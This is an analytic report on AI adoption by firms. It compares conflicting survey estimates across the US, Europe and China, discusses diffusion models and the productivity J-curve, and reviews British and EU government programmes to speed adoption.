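| Total | 100 | 5,450 | 13 | 2,045 |

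Only 13 percent of firms use AI, but they employ 37.5 percent of workers. The first figure is more useful for working out how many businesses have yet to start, and the second for estimating how many people might encounter AI at work. The second is an upper limit, because it counts every worker at a 500-person firm even if only the marketing team uses AI.

Employment is just as concentrated in the United States, where firms with 250 or more workers make up 0.9 percent of all firms but have 56 percent of the employees. This helps explain why *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives in four countries, put AI use at 69 percent, as reported in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). In the American part of the survey, more than a quarter of the firms had at least 250 workers, and the figure weighted by employment was 78 percent.

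Allen thinks the difference between the samples is the most important reason this figure is so far above the Census Bureau's 18 percent. The supplement, published a month after Allen's note, makes that harder to believe. Its employment-weighted figure is 32 percent, so weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys.

Allen offers several possible explanations for the other 46 points. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form. But only 10 to 11 percent of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI, and counting all of those firms as users would raise the total to only 29 percent. Executives may also feel pressure to report that they use AI. Firms answering the Census Bureau may still assume that only substantial use counts, because the survey asked a stricter question for two years. No one has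 measured how much each explanation contributes.

Surveys of workers give yet another estimate. In a household survey in November 2025, about 41 percent of the American workforce used generative AI for work, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week. A worker who used a chatbot once without telling their employer would count in the 41 percent, but a survey of firms might well miss them.

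### Whether a trial counts

Goldman Sachs' figure of 86 percent comes from a survey of 2,473 former participants in its 10,000 Small Businesses programme. Owners who join a programme to improve their business are probably keener than most to try new tools. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 15 percent of the firms had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and that many of the others used it for selected activities or were still experimenting.

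The consultancy McKinsey got a similar result in a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, where one department using AI is enough for a yes. The payments company Ramp avoids self-reporting by looking at what its business customers buy. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of them paid for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), explains that this measure misses free tools and includes subscriptions nobody uses. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American firms.

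The threshold for counting a firm as an AI adopter can matter as much as the choice of firms. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score large listed American companies on what they said about AI in their annual filings, and checked its work by hand. Scores ran from 1, for no evidence of adoption, to 5, for AI embedded across the business. For 2025, about 82 percent of companies scored at least 2, which includes those only exploring AI. Only 21 percent scored 4 or 5, meaning that they used AI in production and expected it to affect their finances, and 11 percent scored 5.

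So the same companies, in the same documents, have an adoption rate of 82, 21 or 11 percent. The lower figures are probably the better guide to how far AI has changed large companies, since the law forbids misleading statements in these filings. They may be slightly low, because a company has no reason to tell investors about a use too small to affect its results.

### Growth inside firms that already use AI

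None of these percentages measures how intensively firms use AI, but a developer's own records can. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI and the other two are academics who took part as paid contractors, so all five had a financial tie to the company whose product they were studying. However, outsiders could not have done the study without OpenAI's data.

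Total output, measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models generate), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had already adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold. Because these organisations produced all of the June 2025 output, they account for about half of the total growth, and newer customers account for the rest.

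Tokens are an imperfect measure of how much work AI does, because a long answer counts for more than a short one even if it is no more useful. The data also leave out personal accounts and software that uses OpenAI's models through the API.

American listed companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than those that did not, and spent more heavily on research and development and on sales and administration. Some of the "non-adopters" may have been using a competitor's product, which Chatterji and colleagues think would tend to make the differences look smaller than they are. Across 1,764 organisations that were still customers six months after adopting, early-career staff sent many more messages than senior staff. This sample excludes any organisations that gave up sooner.

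Developers' records can show more automation than the Census supplement because they count uses, while the supplement counts firms. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that 77 percent of business use of Anthropic's models through its programming interface involved automation, with the model completing the task and people contributing little. Two-thirds of AI-using firms, however, told the Census Bureau that AI only assisted their workers. In Anthropic's count, a company whose software sends a million requests a day outweighs thousands of firms whose staff occasionally want help with a letter. Firms that connect their software to a model also usually do so to automate something.

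### Europe and China

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 percent of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024 and 7.7 percent in 2021. National shares ranged from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Some of these figures are already out of date. Germany's share rose from 26 percent in 2025 to 37 percent in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The Czech share nearly doubled, to about 35 percent, according to Centrum.cz's *Češi ve velkém objevují umělou inteligenci. Výrazně přibylo uživatelů i mezi seniory* (2026).

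These surveys are not good evidence that either Germany or the United States leads in AI use, because the ranking depends on the questionnaire. Germany's figure is 37 percent and America's is 25 percent, but Eurostat's survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, and about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five. A gap remains among firms of similar size. Destatis found AI in use at 73 percent of German firms with 250 or more employees, while Willison's figure for American firms of that size is 40.7 percent. The European survey covers a list of specific AI technologies and has no two-week limit, so firms have more ways to answer yes. When executives in both countries took part in the same survey, the United States led by 78 percent to 65.

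Estimates vary widely even within Germany. In March 2026 Bitkom, an association of digital companies, reported that 41 percent of firms with at least 20 employees used AI (*Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft*, 2026). In September it reported 57 percent (*Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI*, 2026). KfW Research, the state development bank's research arm, put the share at 20 percent for small and medium-sized firms, but its figure covers 2022 to 2024 and includes the very smallest firms (*Small and medium-sized enterprises are increasingly using artificial intelligence*, 2026). Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) found that 24 percent of German establishments used generative AI in 2025, where an establishment can be a single branch of a larger company.

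An EU survey in October 2026 found that 42 percent of small and mid-sized firms used AI or "algorithmic management". Algorithmic management covers software that helps managers schedule, monitor or assess staff, and it does not always involve AI. Most users described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*.

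China is even harder to compare because its most widely quoted official figure counts people rather than firms. The China Internet Network Information Center put the number of generative AI users at 515 million in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Many of them may only use a chatbot at home, so the figure isn't comparable with Eurostat's 20 percent of firms.

### Did adoption stall in 2025?

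In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data showing that AI use at large American firms had started to fall. People were still saying in early 2026 that adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the Census survey that the employment-weighted share using AI had dropped by a percentage point, to 11 percent. It also cited a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues, in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46 percent in June 2025 to 37 percent in September. Ramp's figure had levelled off at about 40 percent.

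The Census evidence that AI use fell among large firms was weak. About 20,000 firms answer each survey, and 2.2 percent of them, or roughly 440, have 250 or more workers. If 12 percent of those 440 firms use AI, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Apollo averaged six surveys, which narrows the margin to a little over one point, but the fall was only about two points. The figures also came from the old question, so they excluded most of the office work for which firms mainly use AI.

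Growth probably did slow for a while in mid-2025, since Ramp's payment data also showed a slowdown and Allen found one that spring. It then picked up again, and the household survey recorded its fastest growth yet in work use of generative AI in the three months to November 2025. Under the Census Bureau's broader question, use at firms with 250 or more workers rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October, and Ramp's figure reached 55.9 percent in September. ChatGPT Enterprise's sevenfold growth began in June 2025, so firms that already had AI were using much more of it while adoption seemed to have stopped. In late October 2026, 62 percent of American firms still told the Census Bureau that they had not used AI in the previous two weeks.

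## What slows firms down, and when do productivity gains appear?

Some firms have not adopted AI because they have not yet learned what it could do for them. Others have looked into it and decided it would not pay. Economists have a model of diffusion for each situation, and the two models imply different policies.

### Contagion and thresholds

In the contagion model, firms learn about a technology from earlier users, so it spreads like an infection. Few firms can teach others at the start, and few are left to learn at the end, so adoption is slow, then fast, then slow again. The usual equation for this S-curve is

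F(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − m))).

Here F(t) is the share of firms that have adopted the technology by time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt it. The constant b sets the speed of the spread, m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and exp is the exponential function. Adoption is at 10 percent of the ceiling when exp(−b(t − m)) equals 9, and at 90 percent when it equals 1/9. Those dates fall (ln 9)/b years before and after m, so adoption takes 2(ln 9)/b, or about 4.39/b, years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. If b is 0.5, that is about 8.8 years.

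Early data are a poor guide to the share of firms that will eventually use AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, AI use rose from 17.3 percent of American firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Logistic curves with different ceilings can fit both figures exactly. If every firm will eventually use AI, the growth rate b is about 0.5, and half of all firms will be using it around the end of 2028. If the ceiling is 50 percent, b is about 0.68 and adoption reaches its midpoint, 25 percent of firms, in autumn 2026, so growth is about to slow.

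In the threshold model, a firm adopts a technology when its expected gain exceeds the cost, which falls over time. Suppose an inspection system saves a brake maker $1,000 per employee over the system's life. Installing it costs $1 million regardless of factory size, and that cost halves every two years. A maker with 2,000 employees buys the system at once, one with 100 waits nearly seven years, and one with ten waits more than thirteen, even though none of them learns anything from the others. If most firms have middling gains and only a few have very large or very small ones, adoption will again follow an S-curve, so researchers can't tell from the curve's shape which model is right.

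The contagion model supports using demonstration factories, published results and advisers who carry know-how between firms, because each early adopter brings in others. Under the threshold model, the owner of the ten-person firm could be right not to buy even after seeing the technology work. That model supports subsidies, training and other measures that lower the cost. But if the cost halves every two years, a subsidy that covers half of it only brings each purchase forward by two years.

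### Which model fits AI?

In *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2023) used the websites of 1.14 million firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to study whether AI adoption spreads from firm to firm. They trained a language model to separate paragraphs that only discussed AI from those that showed deeper knowledge, such as a description of an AI product or of AI staff. They counted a firm as an adopter if its website had at least one paragraph showing deeper knowledge, and only 1.5 percent of firms qualified in early 2022. For about 381,000 of the firms, they used links between websites to identify which firms had dealings with each other.

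Firms were more likely to have adopted AI if others in their industry or region had done so. When the share of adopters in an industry was ten percentage points higher, a firm's probability of having adopted AI was about two points higher, a large difference given how few firms had adopted it. Mutual links with firms that had deep AI knowledge also predicted adoption, but mutual links with firms that only wrote about AI did not. Adopters were mostly connected to one another, which Dahlke and colleagues think may explain why AI had spread so slowly.

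The data come from a single point in time, however, and the threshold model could produce a similar pattern. If machine vision is profitable for one electronics manufacturer, it is probably profitable for its competitors, and they may all buy it without learning from each other. A firm may also link to an AI supplier because it is already a customer. Larger firms were more likely to adopt, as the threshold model predicts. A model with only sector, region and basic facts about each firm had a pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, of 0.207, and adding the contagion measures raised it only to 0.245.

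If know-how passes from person to person, AI should spread more slowly to places far from where that know-how is produced. Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024) tested this in *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, using American job advertisements from 2007 to 2019. They identified hotspots where researchers had produced many AI papers and patents before 2007, then measured how fast AI jobs grew as a share of vacancies elsewhere. An extra 200 kilometres from the nearest hotspot was associated with 17 percent slower growth. For developers of software applications, who often adapt AI to new purposes, growth was 27 percent slower.

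Travel time and time zones made no difference once the researchers accounted for distance, so difficulty meeting or collaborating probably doesn't explain the effect. State borders accounted for a fifth of it. Americans are much more likely to move within their own state than an equal distance into another, so Hunt and colleagues suggest that borders may keep AI workers and their knowledge from spreading. But their evidence that distance slows adoption itself was mixed. The results support contagion among people who build and adapt AI, but not necessarily among firms that only use it.

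Experiments can separate the influence of other firms from reasons to adopt that firms have in common. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, asked firms how many similar companies had invested in AI, at home and in Germany, France and Italy. Most guessed far too low. The researchers then gave half of the firms the true figures. Those firms planned to devote 10.1 percent of their investment to AI, compared with 8.3 percent among the rest, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Raising a firm's estimate of its domestic competitors' future investment by one percentage point raised its own expected investment rate by 0.57 points. News about foreign firms had no significant effect.

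A similar experiment in Italy gave a weaker result for AI. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) found that news of competitors' adoption raised firms' plans for robots. It found no significant effect on plans for AI, but could not rule out a modest one. The experiment covered roughly 3,000 firms in a long-running Bank of Italy survey, according to Harvard's D3 institute. Both experiments measured plans rather than purchases, and neither can show whether firms respond because they have learned more about how well AI works or because they fear losing customers.

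Plant managers' explanations fit both models. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43 percent of managers in a 2021 survey named cost as the main thing preventing or delaying AI use. Another 28 percent had trouble finding a use for it, and 12 percent lacked expertise at the plant. Other firms' experience might help with both problems. Only about 1 percent blamed uncertainty about regulation or standards.

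Since 2021, trying AI has become cheap. A small firm can pay for a few subscriptions, which may be why firms with fewer than five workers now use AI slightly more than those with five to nine. For most serious uses, what keeps a firm from adopting AI is now everything it has to do around the model, rather than the price of the model.

### What a firm needs besides the model

Some firms are slow to adopt AI because they lack absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge. For example, a brake maker with nobody who understands error rates cannot judge a salesman's claim that an inspection system is 99 percent accurate. Firms build this capacity mostly through related work, so those that already use data well find AI easier to adopt, and others may fall further behind.

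In *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms*, Garbers and Gregory (2026) found that European firms need workers with basic data skills to adopt AI at all, and that specialised skills such as machine learning make adoption more likely still. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that AI use in American manufacturing is associated with cloud computing and predictive software, but not with older on-site computers. Having data is not enough by itself. In the 2021 survey, 91 percent of plants kept at least some information in digital form and nearly 65 percent used predictive software, but only about 23 percent used any AI.

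Even a capable firm has to make complementary investments in data, training, software and reorganisation. Before the brake maker can benefit from its inspection system, it has to photograph and label thousands of parts, connect the cameras to the line, teach inspectors when to overrule the system, and decide who is responsible for a wrong call. Castellacci argues that these costs rise with the novelty of the use, and that a firm building its own system needs more of these investments than one buying from a supplier. Castellacci also expects firms to find cost savings from AI easiest to prove, increased sales harder, and help with inventing something hardest. If so, firms will tend to choose modest uses whose financial benefits they can show.

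### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that complementary investment can make productivity appear to fall before it rises, forming a J shape on a graph. This is partly because of how statisticians account for investment. They record a company's purchase of a furnace as an investment, but if its staff spend a year labelling photographs and rewriting procedures, statisticians record the hours as labour and don't usually count what the staff have made.

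Suppose a brake maker has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of output a year. It assigns ten of them to prepare for AI in the first year and five in the second. AI raises the output of the remaining production workers by 4 percent in the second year and 12 percent in the third.

| Year | Workers in production | Workers preparing for AI | Output | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the preparation |
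| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | $9.88 million | $98,800 | $103,800 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $11.2 million | $112,000 | $112,000 |

The last column values a year of preparation at $100,000 per worker, the output those workers would otherwise have produced. Counted this way, productivity never fell. The measured 10 percent fall in the first year came from leaving out $1 million of data and know-how. In the third year, the factory seems to get more from its recorded equipment than it really does, because it is also using $1.5 million of assets that don't appear in any accounts.

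A firm's productivity can also really fall. If the new system stops the line twice a day, the factory makes fewer brakes. At first, this looks the same in the statistics as a dip that better accounting would remove, but only the real dip leaves the firm worse off. Neither kind of dip guarantees a later rise, since the firm may have prepared for something that never works.

### Losses and gains in American factories

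McElheran and colleagues looked for the dip inside individual businesses. They used a mandatory 2021 Census Bureau survey of manufacturing plants, which asked about AI in tasks such as quality control, maintenance and scheduling, and data tracking about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. All the data predate ChatGPT, so the study covers machine vision, AI-enabled robots and similar systems.

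The researchers measured total factor productivity, the output a business gets from a given amount of labour, equipment and other inputs. In the 2021 survey, plants one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use were 1.33 percent less productive, after the researchers adjusted for size, age, management, education and other technology. They also compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017, assuming that almost none used AI in 2012, and found a loss of around 2 percent.

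Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the productivity loss. A third method, which tries to correct for this, gave a loss of 44 percent. It uses the survey question about barriers and assumes that a plant's AI expertise affects its productivity only by making it more likely to use AI. In two groups of plants where expertise had no effect on AI use, the researchers found no significant productivity difference either, as the assumption requires.

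The 44 percent figure is still not a good estimate for a typical factory, and the estimates of 1 to 2 percent are a safer guide. The higher figure describes the roughly 3 percent of plants in the sample that would have used AI only if they had the expertise to hand, and these were much less digitalised than average. Plants that reported no shortage of expertise also used only about 8 percent more AI than the others, so the method greatly magnifies any other difference between the two groups.

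Other changes suggest the losses were real and not just an accounting effect. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. McElheran and colleagues suggest that a plant unsure of its new system may keep a backup line running, much as ECMWF kept running its physics-based forecasts alongside AIFS.

Older plants lost the most. Among those at least 25 years old, the researchers trace about half of the loss to plants abandoning management practices that had worked. Shop-floor workers took part less often in reviewing performance figures and knew less about production targets. In a brake factory, for example, the whiteboard where inspectors wrote down recurring defects might disappear along with the inspectors. Younger firms and firms that pursued growth in new markets did better. Plants that make a few products in a continuous flow also lost less, probably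 because their work is easier to predict.

The gains came later, as firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years in sales, employment and output per worker. A standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8 percent more employment growth, in a period when manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 percent. Among younger plants, it was associated with about 2 percent more growth in labour productivity. But these figures cover only businesses that survived until 2021, so they leave out any that went bankrupt after a failed AI project. The researchers also don't know when each firm started using AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts.

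Yu and colleagues found a different J-curve among large listed companies, this one in profit margins as firms moved from no AI to deep integration. They found no association between AI adoption and revenue per employee. They don't claim that AI caused the higher profits. Two-thirds of the most advanced adopters were technology companies, whose margins may be high for other reasons.

### What executives report

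Most executives report neither a dip nor a gain in productivity from AI. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives reported that it had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment.

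Executives might not notice a small effect. If AI raises a firm's sales per employee by 0.5% in a year when changes in demand move that figure by 5%, the finance department is unlikely to notice. A firm partway through its complementary investments could also have losses in one department that offset gains in another. Still, the executives' answers are hard to reconcile with a large effect in most firms.

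The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percent a year. American executives expected 2.25 percent over the three years. About half of the average gain would come from employing fewer people, since executives expected employment to fall by 0.7 percent and output to rise by 0.8 percent. Employees, who were surveyed only in the United States, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Executives know their own businesses, but they have little experience of productivity gains from AI on which to base a forecast.

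### What the national figures show

AI is already affecting the American economy through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. The figure is small because most of the equipment is imported. Rising share prices, which make households feel richer and spend more, bring the total to about 0.6 percent.

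These estimates measure demand, not whether AI makes a brake factory more efficient. They would be the same if the data centres turned out to be useless, at least until investors noticed. Furman excludes productivity gains from using AI from the calculation and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

Economists disagree about how much AI has raised national productivity. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the J-curve's "harvest phase". Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

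Output per worker can rise because firms work their existing staff and machines harder. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. Total factor productivity, corrected for how hard firms worked their staff and machines, grew by only 0.07 percent.

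That figure is evidence against productivity gains in early 2026, but it doesn't show that AI will fail to produce them later. The J-curve predicts weak measured productivity while firms are investing in data and training. This makes it hard to disprove, since weak figures fit both a technology in its investment phase and one that doesn't work. It would count against the J-curve if a group of firms had made their complementary investments years ago and still had no productivity gains.

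Industry figures are a little more encouraging. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth in recent years, by similar amounts in Europe and the United States. They don't claim that AI caused the faster growth. Software companies, for instance, might adopt AI early but become more productive quickly for other reasons.

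### Large savings on tasks, small gains in total

Experiments and field studies have found that AI makes people more productive at particular jobs, including writing software and answering customers' questions. These results are compatible with tiny national gains, because most work is something else. As a first approximation, the share of all working time that AI frees is

share of working time spent on tasks where AI helps × share of that time it saves.

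According to the early estimate that Narayanan cites, people used generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. If AI cut the time for each task by a quarter, it would save between 0.1 and 0.9 percent of working time. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Doubling the hours in which people use AI would save at least as much time as doubling the savings on each task.

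Time saved does not always become output. If a brake factory's furnaces can cast only 10,000 parts a day, inspecting the parts in half the time won't raise production. The factory gains only when it moves inspectors to other work, cuts staff or buys another furnace. An office worker who finishes a report an hour early may not spend the hour on something useful. The most common business use of AI in the United States is sales and marketing, and if every brake maker writes better brochures, they may only take customers from one another without selling more brakes overall.

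According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), general-purpose technologies usually get better and cheaper first, then attract wide adoption and investment, and only then produce measurable gains in national productivity. In late 2026, AI is somewhere in the middle of that sequence, with adoption rising quickly but most firms still using it lightly.

### The cost of checking

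Someone usually has to check what an AI system produces, and this can use up much of the time it saves. Say a person needs T minutes to do a task by hand. With AI, the person spends d minutes giving instructions and c minutes checking the result, and there is a probability p that the result is bad enough to do again by hand. AI saves time on average only if

d + c + pT < T.

Take a report that takes an hour to write by hand, with five minutes for instructions.

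| | Checking | Chance of redoing it | Average time with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to check | 15 minutes | 20% | 5 + 15 + 12 = 32 minutes |
| Hard to check | 40 minutes | 20% | 5 + 40 + 12 = 57 minutes |
| Hard to check, better model | 40 minutes | 5% | 5 + 40 + 3 = 48 minutes |

When the report is hard to check, AI saves only three minutes. A model that fails a quarter as often saves only nine more, because the person still has to read everything to find the few reports that are wrong. Tasks that are quick to check therefore tend to benefit first. A programmer can run automated tests in seconds, whereas a lawyer has to look up the cases that a draft cites.

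Firms can also save time by checking less. If the person reads only one report in ten, the average time with the better model falls to about nine minutes, but 4.5 percent of all reports go out with serious mistakes. The firm's productivity figures reflect the time saved immediately, but the mistakes only later or not at all. In the brake factory, the biggest saving comes when the system starts scrapping and passing parts without human review. If it passes a cracked part, much of the harm falls on the driver and doesn't reduce the factory's output per worker.

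## What are governments doing to speed the transfer?

Many governments now pay for some of the work firms must do to put an AI model to use, or try to make that work cheaper. The United States published its plan in July 2025 and the European Union in October 2025. Britain and Canada followed in 2026, and China has made the spread of AI through industry part of its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The plans include many of the same measures, but the governments disagree about what is holding firms back.

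### Six kinds of measure

| Obstacle | Measure | What it might mean for the brake maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system costs too much, or nobody knows where to start | Grants, vouchers and advice | A voucher pays for half of a trial on one line |
| Staff can't judge or run the system | Courses, scholarships and placements | A graduate spends a year at the plant setting up the cameras |
| Developers lack computers or examples to train on | Public computing power and shared data | Several manufacturers pool their photographs of cracked castings |
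| Research stays in the laboratory | Joint projects and pilot sites | A university tries its method on a working line |
| Suppliers can't find a first customer | Government purchasing | A state railway buys the inspection software first and shows that it works |
| Officials have other priorities | Targets | The regional development office has to report how many local factories use AI |

Advice and pilot sites fit the contagion model of diffusion, and vouchers fit the threshold model. Public computing power directly helps companies that build or heavily adapt models. Everyone else, such as a brake maker that rents a finished inspection system, benefits only through the products those companies sell.

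Most press releases about these plans describe money that a government has announced but not yet budgeted. After a budget provides the money, an agency still has to invite applications, choose winners and pay them. An announcement doesn't always mean extra money, because ministers can also rename part of an existing programme.

### Britain

Ahead of a lecture on 17 March 2026, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, set the aim that the UK would adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. HM Treasury's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’* (2026) presented the aim alongside £2.5 billion for AI and quantum technology. About £2 billion was for quantum technology, according to Business News Wales' *UK 'Will Win the AI Adoption Race,' Chancellor Says*. The other £500 million was for a Sovereign AI Fund to back British AI companies, and none of the £2.5 billion would help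 a manufacturer, such as a brake maker, buy or install the technology.

It is also hard to judge whether the aim has been met. "Fastest" could mean the largest share of firms using AI or the largest rise in that share, and national surveys use different questions. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in four countries the same questions, but only three of those countries are in the G7.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced more than £200 million of support for AI adopters alongside the AI Adoption Summit on 8 June, in *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. About half, £100 million, expands BridgeAI, which matches British companies with British AI suppliers and helps them with skills, practical advice and assurance (evidence that a system does what its supplier claims). Another £53 million is for new adoption projects, including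 an expansion of Tech Town, a programme that Barnsley in northern England pioneered. Each AI Growth Zone, an area the government has chosen for data centres, gets £5 million to help local firms adopt AI and train their staff.

BridgeAI favours British suppliers in order to build up the country's own AI industry. This can conflict with its aim of helping firms adopt AI, since the best inspection system for a British brake maker may be German.

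The £53 million includes £4 million to place up to 50 top university scholars in industry, or £80,000 each if all the placements go ahead. BT and Universal Music were among the first companies to sign up, and both could probably recruit such people without help. A separate training programme, AI Skills Boost, had recorded 1.7 million completed courses by June, although one person can complete several. The government hopes to give 10 million workers key AI skills by 2030.

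Other parts of the June plan cost little. More than 30 large companies, including Rolls-Royce, agreed to share data on how they use AI, which could give smaller firms some of the evidence they lack in the contagion model. The government also asked an "AI champion" from each of several industries to write an adoption plan. The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) covers six sectors, from advanced manufacturing to the creative industries, and identifies shared problems with skills, access to data, uncertainty about governance, and moving from pilots to sustained use. In mid-November the clean energy plan was still an interim version, and the financial services plan, which the government still listed as due "this summer", had not been published.

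By late July Britain had a new government under Andy Burnham, which was more interested in hardware. The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026) reported a £1.1 billion push centred on making AI chips in Britain. On 24 October the new Chancellor, John Healey, announced a further package ahead of the Budget. The items with stated amounts in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) total £621 million.

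| Purpose | Sum | Main items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | £415 million | £165 million against biological threats, £130 million for cyber defence, £120 million for the AI Security Institute |
| British AI companies and chip design | £138 million | £60 million to invest in companies, £60 million to buy research and development from them, £18 million for a chip design academy |
| Local adoption | £30 million | Partnerships of councils, businesses, universities and colleges |
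| Research on AI's economic effects | £23 million | The AI Economics Institute, over three years |
| Prize | £15 million | AI that solves common problems, starting with health |

Two-thirds of the money is for security and about 5 percent is for local adoption. The Treasury argues that security will help adoption, because businesses and public services must be able to withstand AI-enabled threats before they can benefit. That is plausible for a bank or a power company, but less so for a small manufacturer, whose main obstacles are cost and finding a use for AI.

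There is much less information about what Britain has spent than about what it has promised. Reeves told the June summit that the Sovereign AI Unit had made three equity investments and given six companies computing power. Highways Magazine reported that the government had already allocated £2 billion for AI from 2026-27 to 2029-30, partly to expand its public computing resource for researchers twentyfold. According to BusinessCloud, the government also launched a process to spend up to £250 million on computing for researchers and start-ups. Some of the later packages may draw on the £2 billion, so adding up all the announcements could count the same money twice.

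### The European Union

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (8 October 2025) asks companies and public bodies to follow an "AI first policy", which means considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve, while weighing its benefits and risks. The Commission, the EU's executive, allocated about €1 billion to the strategy from existing programmes, chiefly the research fund Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe programme. Cyprus Mail's *EU rolls out $1.1 billion plan to ramp up AI* (2025) reported that the Commission hoped national governments and companies would add matching funds. Six months later, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* described the €1 billion as "earmarked" for funding calls, a stage at which most applicants have not yet received any money.

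If manufacturers received the whole billion euros, each of the EU's 2.2 million manufacturing enterprises would get about €450. The Commission has mostly chosen to fund things that many firms can share. Its "acceleration pipelines" will support manufacturing tools from the laboratory until they are mature enough for a working factory. It also plans to have manufacturers pool data through trusted third parties, which would hold the data and protect each firm's intellectual property. This could help with rare faults. If fifty brake plants each have four photographs of a dangerous type of crack, no single plant has enough to train or test a system properly, but together they have 200.

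The EU also has 19 AI Factories, which are public supercomputing centres that researchers and start-ups can use to build models. Thirteen "antennas" provide regional access to them. Seven much larger AI gigafactories, where companies could train advanced models, were still being planned in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

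Unlike Britain, the EU has a numerical target, which *EU mobilises €1 billion to catch up on AI* (The Brussels Times, 2025) gives as 75 percent of businesses using AI by 2030. Eurostat's figure for 2025 was 20 percent, so the share would have to rise by 11 percentage points a year, compared with 6.5 points in the year to 2025. But the 2022 law that set the target counts firms that use AI, big data or cloud computing, so a firm that uses cloud computing could count towards the target without using any AI.

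On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the special envoy for industrial AI, gave Commission president Ursula von der Leyen a further set of proposals, *Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity*. He had been due to report in March 2027 but brought the work forward because AI was moving so quickly. Von der Leyen said that European innovation must reach hospitals, factories and farms "in months, not in years".

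The blueprint has ten initiatives, six for sectors such as health, transport and advanced manufacturing and four for the underlying technology. ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026) lists several goals for 2030. Large engineering companies would use industrial AI models and agents that design and run production as standard, and smaller ones would get support. Seven percent of Europeans would use driverless vehicles. Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity would rise from under 5 percent to 15 percent. Growth in capacity elsewhere makes this last goal harder to reach. If global capacity doubled every year for four years, Europe's would have to grow about 48-fold.

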